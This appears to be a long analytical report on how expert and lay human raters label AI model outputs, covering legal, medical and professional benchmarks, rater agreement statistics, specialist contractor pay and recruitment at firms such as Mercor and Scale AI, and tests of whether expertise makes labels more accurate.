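The researchers had no answer key, so they created differences in quality themselves. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" versions that differed in traits such as precision, completeness and nuance. The lawyers compared some versions in pairs and scored others with rubrics that legal experts had written.

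| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the version meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

These percentages don't exactly measure label accuracy, because an "excellent" version could turn out worse than a "good" one. The poor result for rubrics may also reflect what these particular rubrics covered, since versions of different quality received the same score on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

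Pooling the lawyers' choices helped a great deal. For most tasks, the combined ranking of the three quality levels was close to the intended one (an average rank correlation of 0.91). We would expect this if individual lawyers made many mistakes, but different ones.

But the better versions were also usually longer, so a shared preference for length would produce the same ranking. Yang and colleagues tested this on 300 comparisons by rewriting the weaker version to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If that share applied to every comparison, removing the effect of length would reduce the 66.9% to about 56%. The researchers rightly add that longer legal work may be better, because covering exceptions takes space. Still, the median time of under two minutes left little opportunity to check those exceptions.

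A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different texts written to the same quality levels, so agreement on identical texts could be higher.

### Agreeing on criteria and applying them

Akyürek and colleagues asked 182 professionals to write 1,100 tasks, 500 in law and 600 in finance. Everyone who worked on the legal tasks had a law degree. Each task's writer also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. The criteria had weights from −10 to +10, as in HealthBench, but the writer first placed each criterion on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental". Another expert reviewed the work and suggested changes.

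Experts who hadn't written the tasks later judged 93.9% of the criteria to be valid. This check is useful for catching mistakes, but approving a sensible criterion is much easier than thinking of it. The figure doesn't show that a second lawyer would have written the same list, assigned the same weights or noticed a missing item.

Experts agreed less about whether answers met the criteria. Two experts graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.59. That is higher than the roughly 0.36 estimated above for physicians in HealthBench, perhaps because the instructions called for criteria that most readers would apply the same way. The model o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.60).

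### What specialists notice, and what an answer key changes

Raters usually use a rubric or a pairwise choice to judge a finished answer, but a good lawyer often starts by asking questions. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), Escher, Elliott and colleagues had four attorneys each review ten chatbot conversations in their own field (immigration, foreclosure or personal injury). The attorneys found that chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, chatbots presented options without learning enough about the person's situation, an omission that a migrant would have had little chance of noticing. Some of the suggested steps would have made migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them.

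The attorneys knew they were reviewing chatbots and had no lawyers' conversations for comparison, so their reviews can't show how much better a lawyer would have done. Lawyers also have a commercial interest in who may give legal advice. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers start more complaints about unlicensed practice than consumers do.

When an official answer exists, raters need much less expertise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and relevant documents. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.88, and according to the paper, the grading didn't require specialised legal knowledge. Writing the official answers still required knowledge of the law.

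An answer key may not be enough for an automated judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o, by then an older model, was given the criteria and the correct legal analysis to grade models' attempts at a Polish legal exam. Its scores for style were close to the examining committee's, but it largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found. An automated judge did better in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), matching the majority label of three legally trained annotators 84% of the time.

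No published study seems to have had lawyers and laypeople label the same pairs of legal answers, so we don't know how often a client's choice would differ from a lawyer's, or how often the lawyer would be right when they disagreed. We can't work this out from the experiments above, because the laypeople and the lawyers judged different texts on different scales. Researchers could start by having lawyers rate Schneiders and colleagues' 36 published answers under the law as it stood in 2024, without telling them who wrote each answer.

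### Professionals in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended blind comparison to other professional work, including nursing, engineering and journalism as well as law. OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) to write tasks based on their own work and complete them. Each task took a professional about seven hours on average.

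For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's. They saw the request and its files, weren't told who had produced which version, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The experts judged partly on presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt that mostly told GPT-5 to check its layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. Formatting matters in professional work, but fixing it doesn't make a model better at law or accounting.

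Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same piece of work:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A tie paired with a clear preference counts as half agreement. Human experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time on this measure, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

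Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, which matters most for weak models. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each independently picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. The researchers note that agreement was highest for the less capable models.

The automated grader also agreed less with the experts when it judged the stronger OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured work like its own. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). With so few comparisons, its true rate could be from about 55% to 84%, so this isn't evidence that automated judges have caught up with human experts.

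### What 71% agreement means for a single label

If every comparison has a right verdict, experts who agree 70.8% of the time can be right at most 85% of the time on average, because whenever two disagree, at least one is wrong. Their actual accuracy could be lower. Very different situations would produce the same agreement, as these invented cases show (ignoring ties).

| Possible situation | What one expert's label is worth |
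|---|---|
| Every comparison has a right verdict, and each expert independently finds it 82% of the time | It is right 82% of the time |
| The same, except that 82% of experts choose wrongly on 30% of comparisons | It is right 63% of the time |
| There is no right verdict, and professional opinion always splits 82 to 18 | It matches the majority view 82% of the time |
| Experts are unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest | It reflects a consensus on 42% and is a coin toss on 58% |

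In the first situation, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. Extra votes would help much less in the others. The experts' written reasons could help a developer tell these situations apart, since someone can check a claim like "The cited statute doesn't apply here" but not one like "I would have taken a firmer tone."

If experts independently find the right verdict 82% of the time, the automated grader's 65.7% agreement with them would mean that it is right about 74% of the time. The grader would then be eight points less accurate than an expert, although their agreement rates differ by only five points.

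Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. The form described this option as disagreeing with the original grader, so some experts may have been reluctant to choose it.

The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. All of these had counted only as losses in the original choice.

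## How developers moved from crowdworkers to specialists, and what specialists are paid

The experts who judged work for GDPval in 2025 came from the same occupations as the people who produced it. OpenAI had chosen its raters very differently a few years earlier, when most prompts asked for ordinary writing and a careful generalist could judge most of the answers.

### From general screening to subject specialists

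In 2021, OpenAI had contractors compare answers that a model had researched with a web browser. According to *WebGPT* (2021), 10 contractors from Upwork produced about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge AI, a data company, produced the rest. Most had an undergraduate degree or higher. The five busiest supplied about half of the data.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a screening process that checked whether candidates ranked answers as the researchers did, recognised sensitive content and wrote good replies to delicate prompts. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The screening did not test knowledge of medicine, law or mathematics. Of the 19 contractors who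 answered a survey, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate.

This suited the prompts, since about 46% asked for writing and another 11% for ideas, while only 15% were questions. But the contractors had to judge answers to every kind of prompt. The reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, so if 40 people had shared them equally, each would have ranked answers to more than 800. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling this data. It reversed the order for the final evaluations and asked for particular care with medical and legal advice, although nobody had checked whether the contractors could recognise bad advice in those fields.

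The screening doesn't seem to have made the raters more consistent. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group that OpenAI hired without the screening test.

Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (January 2023) reported that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 400 were programmers, who wrote code and explanations rather than preference labels. One developer who took a five-hour unpaid test had to describe in English how he would approach a problem before solving it. If he found a bug, he had to explain what it was and how to correct it, instead of just fixing it. Semafor adds that contractors like these typically have no computer science degree or advanced coding knowledge. They could write basic programs, but many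 would probably have missed the security flaws that stumped the better-trained developers in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

By 2024, OpenAI was using experienced programmers in its CriticGPT experiments, and in 2025 Scale AI hired legal and financial professionals for PRBench. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (June 2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale. The announcement came days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale and hired its founder. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its reliance on Scale, which had met only a small fraction of its data needs. The split is weak evidence of a move towards specialists, because a competitor's investment in a supplier is reason enough to leave it.

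In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 generalist "AI tutors" from the 1,500 people who labelled and categorised data for its chatbot, Grok. It planned to hire more specialists in science and engineering, finance, medicine and coding, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reports that xAI planned to increase the number of specialists tenfold. xAI told staff by email that the change resulted from "a thorough review of our Human Data efforts", according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). Asked for comment, xAI pointed Reuters to a post saying it was hiring across many fields.

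The published part of the email contains no evidence that specialists had produced better labels. The expansion may not have gone to plan. Miller (2026) describes a pause in hiring specialist tutors less than a year later in an unconfirmed report, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*.

Companies that recruit specialists for AI developers grew quickly. Mercor began in 2023 by matching technology companies with engineers abroad, and switched to training data after many developers asked it to find professionals. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the company has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network. It also reports his claim that demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply, though he has an interest in making specialists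 seem scarce.

### Harder questions and written criteria

As models improved, comparisons on easy questions became less useful. Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly 95% of the time, and a rater compares two of its answers to the same question. If the errors are independent, only 9.5% of pairs will contain one right and one wrong answer, which the developer needs to learn about accuracy. In the rest, the rater can judge which answer reads better but not which is correct. If the model is right half the time, 50% of pairs will contain one of each. But if it is right only 1% of the time, the share falls to about 2%, because there is rarely a right answer to choose.

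Someone therefore has to keep finding questions that the model gets wrong. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's specialists do this by writing hard clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems, then correcting the model's answers. Finding such questions is becoming difficult even for specialists. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, devises problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, but the latest version of ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

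Training on comparisons also taught chatbots to sound clever without making them reliable enough to be useful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a growing worry in the industry that this would stall progress. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for good work. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody also argues that developers need rubrics more than raw text. His company, Mercor, sells rubrics, but his argument fits Wen and colleagues' finding that raters sometimes accept convincing wrong answers.

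Companies and journalists often call all of this work "AI training", although the tasks have different products.

| Work | Product | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | A preference label | InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt |
| Judging one answer | Scores or corrections | A Mercor contractor rated chatbot conversations for tone and for following instructions |
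| Writing an answer | An example for the model to imitate | OpenAI's programmers explained and solved coding problems |
| Writing a problem | A question for training or testing | Mercor's doctors write clinical cases that models get wrong |
| Writing a rubric | Criteria for scoring many answers | Mercor contractors list what an ideal answer needs |

One person may do several of these jobs. Katya, a former journalist who had lost most of her content marketing work to AI, spoke to a reporter under a pseudonym. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people each wrote a question a user might ask, an ideal answer and a long list of criteria. Each task took hours. On her second, she rated conversations in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam seemed to be practising their English.

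Only part of developers' spending on specialists therefore goes directly to preference labels. Mercor's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, according to the Turkish news site Bianet, but that covers every kind of work in the table. A rubric can also produce preference labels indirectly. If a model scores two answers against it, the higher-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the developer can repeat this for thousands of pairs without paying the specialist again. A mistake in the rubric will affect all of those pairs.

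### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Most published pay figures come from the companies that are recruiting. Dagens PS collected the following rates after June 2026.

| Group | US dollars per hour | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All Mercor experts | 111 | Average on Mercor's website |
| All Mercor experts | About 125 | Average that Foody gave the magazine Fast Company |
| Doctors | 110–250 | Mercor's advertisements |
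| Finance experts | 60–180 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Lawyers | 60–150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| AI trainers in general | 31 | Mercor's summary of pay data from job sites |

By these figures, the average Mercor expert earns about 3.6 times as much per hour as the average AI trainer. Trainers get $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks.

Individual specialists report pay roughly in line with the advertisements. An Italian lawyer told Fast Company his legal assignments started at around $80 an hour, and a doctor said his rate matched his medical pay.

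The highest rates are probably unusual. One radiologist reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* appeared in February 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*, published in October, described listings with much lower maximum rates for some other specialists. A listing that offers "up to" $400 doesn't show that anyone was paid that much.

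An hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours of work are available. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, August 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that Mercor paid 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. If it pays that much seven days a week, contractors earn about $930 a week on average, which is just over eight hours of work at $111 an hour. Some people work far more than that, so many must work less. A lawyer who multiplied the advertised rate by 40 hours would badly overestimate her likely earnings.

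Developers pay more than contractors receive. At $4 million a day, contractors would receive about $1.5 billion a year, which is nearly three-quarters of Mercor's gross revenue at its June rate.

Unpaid time lowers the real hourly rate further. On Reddit, applicants complain of unpaid tests and of interviews that lead nowhere. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time spent waiting for tasks. Outside the specialist listings, a company recruiting people to label data in Swedish promised €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn have described earning as little as €3. Dagens PS reports both figures but doesn't link the €3 to that company.

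### Rating answers outside one's field

Developers who employ people with relevant knowledge can still send them questions outside their expertise. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new guidelines for raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor, who assessed answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. The old guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* explains that the new ones required them to rate it anyway. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

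Under the new guidelines, raters had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. They could skip a prompt only if a lot of information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping had improved accuracy because the prompt then went to someone who knew more.

Google replied that the ratings didn't directly affect its systems, according to Engadget. Digitpatrox's *Google's contractors told to evaluate Gemini responses outside their expertise* reports that Google also said raters gave feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. This is a reasonable defence for some ratings, since a layperson can judge whether a cardiology answer is readable. But if she also has to rate whether the answer is true, her rating can mislead even if Google uses it only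 to measure quality.

The note could serve the same purpose as an "outside my field" option, but only if it stays attached to the rating when the data moves to another team.

The old rule had a weakness too, since raters could skip a question just because it was tedious. The judges in the Open Proof Corpus could also decline proofs too far from what they knew, but they were a small group of former olympiad competitors who shared the work. A developer with thousands of anonymous raters would need to check what happens to skipped items, because the hardest ones could end up with no labels.

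Recruitment can also go wrong when the job has little to do with the advertised profession. Katie Williams, who studied video editing, applied for a Mercor post as a video editor at up to $45 an hour, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. She has spent about six months captioning clips and rating model-generated videos. Her training may help with the ratings, but describing everything that happens in a clip requires patience more than editing skill.

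### Specialists in name only

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to use authorities in the relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported from internal documents that contributors had flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. According to Futurism, the spam included gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text. Scale could have filtered out spam before delivering the data, so the documents, as Futurism describes them, don't establish how much of it affected Google's models. They do show that people without expertise can get into a programme labelled "expert".

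Some people may claim expertise in good faith, like the crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* who had ticked "English language" as a skill but did no better than the others (68.5% against 69.0%). Both groups earned £15 an hour, a very high rate for the recruiting platform. The researcher wanted linguists, but his criteria for age, sex and native language left too few people to also require a linguistics degree. He chose local students for their results in linguistics classes, and they did better than the crowdworkers. This fits the idea that people's work is a better guide to their expertise than their own claims, but there were only seven students and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

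Real specialists may also hand the work to a chatbot. A Mercor spokeswoman said in an article carried by Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. When contractors use AI this way, the developer pays a specialist's rate for labels it could have got from a model, and those labels may contain the errors the specialist was supposed to catch.

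Ordinary accuracy checks may not expose a crowdworker who secretly uses a model. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the best model was right 94.5% of the time, and only one of the 73 human participants scored higher. A crowdworker who used that model would have looked like one of the best raters in the study.

### Shrinking time limits

OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour rather than by the task, so checking an answer carefully didn't reduce their pay. Some specialists now work under tighter conditions. Bianet interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through one of the recruiting platforms. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last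 two weeks, and she spent much of the remaining time refreshing the page, hoping to find a task.

This is one anonymous account, and Bianet doesn't say how long the tasks took or whether their quality fell. But the incentive to skip checks is clear. If a task allows 30 minutes and checking a doubtful citation would take another 20, a lawyer will probably submit her first impression, because if she checks, she may earn nothing for 50 minutes of work.

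Sudden changes to projects could have a similar effect. Katya's first project stopped after two days and never resumed. When Mercor offered her another one on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Victoria's team leaders rarely answered questions about the guidelines, which kept changing. A consultant told Bianet that the Russian company Yandex paid specialists much less than Mercor but was more stable and had helpful team leaders. Even so, his project ended without notice after two years.

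### Checking credentials and skill

Credentials are easier to verify than competence. Where a profession has a public register, the recruiter can look up a doctor's or lawyer's licence, confirm that the person on the call is the licence holder, and record their specialty and how recently they practised. This catches impostors, but a valid licence won't show whether a gastroenterologist can still judge a heart case.

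Many platforms also use automated interviews. According to Contrary Research, every Mercor candidate takes a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which asks about their CV and tests their knowledge and reasoning. Candidates can retake it up to three times, and some roles also require written exercises in which they analyse a model's answers with a rubric. Bianet reports that such interviewers also assess cadence, filler words and speaking speed. These are poor measures of knowledge in a field such as pharmacology, and they favour candidates who sound fluent and confident, the same qualities that make raters accept wrong answers.

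A low acceptance rate, such as the 1–2% that Mercor reports, doesn't guarantee that the people admitted are specialists. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are specialists. An interview that passes 90% of specialists and 10% of everyone else will admit 90 specialists and 90 others. If everyone who fails can retake the interview up to three times, and luck on each attempt is independent, nearly all the specialists will get in, but so will about 310 of the others, who will make up three-quarters of those admitted. These numbers are invented, and a real interviewer may do much better, but retakes help weak candidates more than strong ones.

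A sample of the actual work is a better test. WebGPT gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeler do the same ones. Much shorter tests are imprecise. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 test comparisons right could have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%. If she gets 80 out of 100 right, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

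The test items need reference answers that don't depend on the opinion of whoever runs the project. OpenAI's researchers could judge whether a candidate labeler for InstructGPT ranked ordinary prompts sensibly, but a pharmacist who disagreed with them about a drug interaction might well have been right. The items should also resemble the job, with convincing wrong answers and the same time limit raters will face.

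Choosing the best scorers creates a further problem, because some of them were lucky. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the researcher removed people who did worse than chance on items that required looking up the context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The remaining 20 people averaged 78.5%, and 18 of them were crowdworkers. So some crowdworkers were good raters, even though ticking the expertise box hadn't identified them. But the average is probably too high, because he selected people partly on the same answers he used to score them. Developers should test selected raters again on new items.

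After hiring, a developer can mix hidden test items into the work to notice when someone tires or starts to rush. It could check for secret chatbot use by including questions that current models are known to get wrong and by occasionally asking a specialist to explain a verdict live. In fields such as law, where few questions have a settled answer, a second specialist could read those explanations and check the cited authorities without knowing which answer the first one chose.

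## When expertise makes labels more accurate and when it only changes them

A developer may check a dietitian's registration and test her on sample items, and still find that she disagrees with a generalist on a third of the pairs they both label. Four tests can help show whether she is catching errors or applying a different standard, though each can mislead.

### Four tests

The most direct test is to score specialists' and non-specialists' labels against reference answers. If the specialists' labels match the reference answers more often, they are more accurate. But if other specialists wrote the reference answers, labels based on a mistaken belief shared by the whole profession will count as accurate. This test also can't explain disagreements about pairs in which both answers are correct.

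A developer can also show lay raters the specialist's reasons and see whether the raters change their labels. Those who switch probably lacked knowledge, while those who don't may be judging by a different standard. If the reason is "this dose is ten times too high", nearly everyone will probably switch, because they already wanted a safe answer and only lacked a fact. If it is "a professional would have explained more", many may keep their original choice.

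But raters also switch labels out of deference to the specialist, or because the reason sounds good. Raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted invented evidence. A control group should therefore read an equally fluent argument for the wrong answer. If 60% switch after reading the specialist's reason and 50% switch after reading the argument for the wrong answer, persuasion accounts for most of the effect.

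A specialist's stated reason may not be the real reason for her choice, either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored patent-based business proposals. They adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background and then adding the criteria she said she used. Adding the criteria made the model match the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine. In the worst case, the match rate fell from 32% to 18%.

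The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also described their criteria after scoring, so some descriptions may be rationalisations. Or the model may have used the criteria badly, which Lin and colleagues can't rule out because they tried only one model and one editing method.

Another test compares agreement within each group to agreement between the groups. For one pair of answers, let p be the share of specialists who choose the first answer and q the share of generalists who do. Two specialists agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a specialist and a generalist agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). It follows that:

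average agreement within the two groups − agreement between them = (p − q)²

If 90% of specialists and 40% of generalists choose the first answer, two specialists agree 82% of the time, two generalists 52%, and a specialist and a generalist 42%. Agreement within the groups averages 67%, which is 25 points higher than agreement between them. This gap is the square of the difference between 90% and 40% (0.5²). If 60% of each group choose the first answer, all three agreement rates are 52% and the gap is zero. So low agreement between specialists and generalists doesn't by itself show that they judge differently, because noisy labels also produce it. A gap does show that they judge differently, but it doesn't show which group is right.

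The last test is to ask raters separately which answer is more accurate, which is clearer and which is better overall. If the specialist and the generalist disagree about accuracy, someone can look up the fact. If they agree about accuracy and clarity but prefer different answers, they are probably weighting those qualities differently.

This works only if raters can judge each question separately. In *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), the answers clinicians chose scored higher on average on every criterion, including clarity (by 0.87 points), alignment with guidelines (0.84) and fairness (0.48). The chosen answers may have been better in every way, or a good overall impression may have raised all their scores. Giving each question to a different group of raters would reduce the second effect.

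### Why experts can agree and still be wrong

Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong, because people who check answers in the same way tend to miss the same errors. For example, the verdicts of Wen and colleagues' programming raters correlated at 0.63 with one another, but at only 0.49 with whether the program passed all its tests. If the raters had made independent errors, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24.

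Most of the raters' agreement therefore came from something other than the programs' correctness, most likely from all of them trying a few simple inputs. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed its two simplest tests, almost as strongly as they correlated with each other.

Professional training can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of physicians who had all learned an outdated rule about a drug. But training also passes on real knowledge, so agreement among specialists is no reason to distrust them. A developer could recruit specialists who trained in different countries or under different guidelines. If they still agree, their agreement is less likely to come from shared training.

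Experts don't always agree with their own earlier scores. When Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, although the rest moved by just one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it is a rough figure. Still, a developer should find out how often each expert repeats their own label before interpreting disagreement between experts.

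Measured agreement also depends on how the developer counts ties. *Fully Open Meditron* compares each clinician's choices with the consensus of the others. The average kappa was 0.32 with ties included and 0.54 without them, so much of the disagreement was probably about whether either answer was better.

### What the earlier cases can show

None of the earlier cases properly tested whether specialists' reasons change lay raters' labels. OpenAI's CriticGPT experiment came closest, but its critiques came from a model, and some were wrong. The table covers the other three tests.

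| Case | Scores against reference answers | Agreement within and between groups | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | Both groups; specialists led by 31 points | No data | Not applicable |
| Misleading answers (Wen and colleagues) | One group; accepted 41% of wrong reading answers before RLHF | One group | No data |
| Medical advice (Shekar and colleagues) | Laypeople only; accepted 87% of low-accuracy answers | No data | Laypeople only |
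| Clinicians' votes (Elhassan and colleagues) | No data | Clinicians only | Clinicians only; chose the answer they scored as safer in 54% of votes |
| Proofs (Dekoninck and colleagues) | No independent reference | Experts only; 90.4% | Correctness only |
| Code (Liu and colleagues) | Developers only; 84.9% for correctness | Developers only | Developers only, on different pairs |
| Legal advice (Schneiders and colleagues) | No data | No data | Laypeople's willingness to act only; 7.23 out of 9 for the model |
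| Professional work (GDPval) | No data | Experts only; 70.8% | No data |

Only GPQA scores specialists and non-specialists on the same kind of item against an answer key, and its participants weren't comparing chatbot answers. Wu and Aji had two groups compare answers with planted errors, but their better-educated judges weren't specialists. Most of the other cases measure how well only one group did, so they don't show how the other would have done on the same answers.

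### Translators and crowdworkers

Studies from other fields do compare the two groups directly, although their reference answers are weaker. For example, a text can have many good translations, but a bilingual reader can still check each one against the original. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowdworkers and professional translators score the same news translations from 0 to 6. People wrote some of the translations, and leading machine translation systems from 2020 produced the rest. These are some of the scores for Chinese to English.

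| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| VolcTrans, the professionals' favourite system | 5.04 | 4.03 |
| THUNLP, the crowdworkers' favourite system | 5.11 | 3.98 |
| Online-B, ranked last by both | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The professionals ranked the two human translations highest, while the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh out of ten. Some of this difference is probably noise, because only 0.08 points separated first place from seventh in the crowdworkers' ranking, and the crowdworkers gave one rating per segment while the professionals gave three.

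A separate group of professionals, who marked the type and severity of each error in the text, also ranked the human translations first. Most of the major errors they found were mistranslations, which another bilingual reader can check against the original. This suggests that the professionals were more accurate and didn't just have different tastes. They didn't favour human work in every respect either, because they marked human translators down more than machines for adding material that wasn't in the original.

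For English to German, one of the translations was a paraphrase that linguists had made as free as possible. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. This is plausible, but the scores were again close. A mix of researchers and translators, who provided the official ratings for a translation contest, ranked the same paraphrase last. Some professional knowledge was apparently not enough for raters to reliably recognise a good paraphrase.

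The professionals who gave scores and those who marked errors ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but their results on individual segments had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5. Ignoring ties, they put two translated segments in the same order about 75% of the time. A ranking averaged over many professional ratings can therefore be reliable even when a single rating isn't.

### Dietitians, psychologists and a model judge

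Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, came close to running all four tests. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared GPT-4o's answers to 25 questions in their field with those of the older GPT-3.5. Ten lay users per field compared the same answers. The researchers reported how often each group agreed with a model judge, GPT-4, but not how often the groups agreed with each other.

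| Agreement on the better answer overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with the model | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with the model | 80% | 80% |

Telling the model to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay users by four. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models may align with lay users because developers train them on lay users' preferences.

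The rates of agreement with the model are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each rate is based on one combined verdict per question across the 25 questions. If so, the lay users matched the model on 20 questions and the dietitians on 16. That four-question difference could easily be chance, although the researchers report it as highly significant. With those counts, the two groups could have agreed with each other on as few as 11 questions or as many as 21.

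The specialists' written reasons are more informative. One dietitian rejected a statement about carbohydrates and risk as untrue, which anyone can check in the literature. A psychologist objected to an answer that told the reader what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. That objection is partly factual, because such symptoms fit many conditions, and partly a judgment about what a chatbot should say to a worried person.

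Other reasons were closer to professional style. Specialists liked answers that referred the reader to a dietitian or therapist, which may be sensible caution or professional habit. A psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because a longer list might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A lay user who heard that explanation might agree, or might still want the full list.

Researchers could show the existing reasons to new lay users and see which ones change their minds. They would also need to ask lay users about accuracy and clarity, because only the specialists answered those questions.

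### Trained writers and general readers

Fiction has no answer key. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people from leading US creative writing programmes to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors. They gave three models from 2024 the same instructions, and also trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and model versions without knowing which was which.

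The table gives the share of choices that went to the model's version. The figures for models that had only received instructions were converted from the published odds ratios.

| Model and question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: better writing | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Trained on the author: better writing | 58% | 70% |
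| Trained on the author: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

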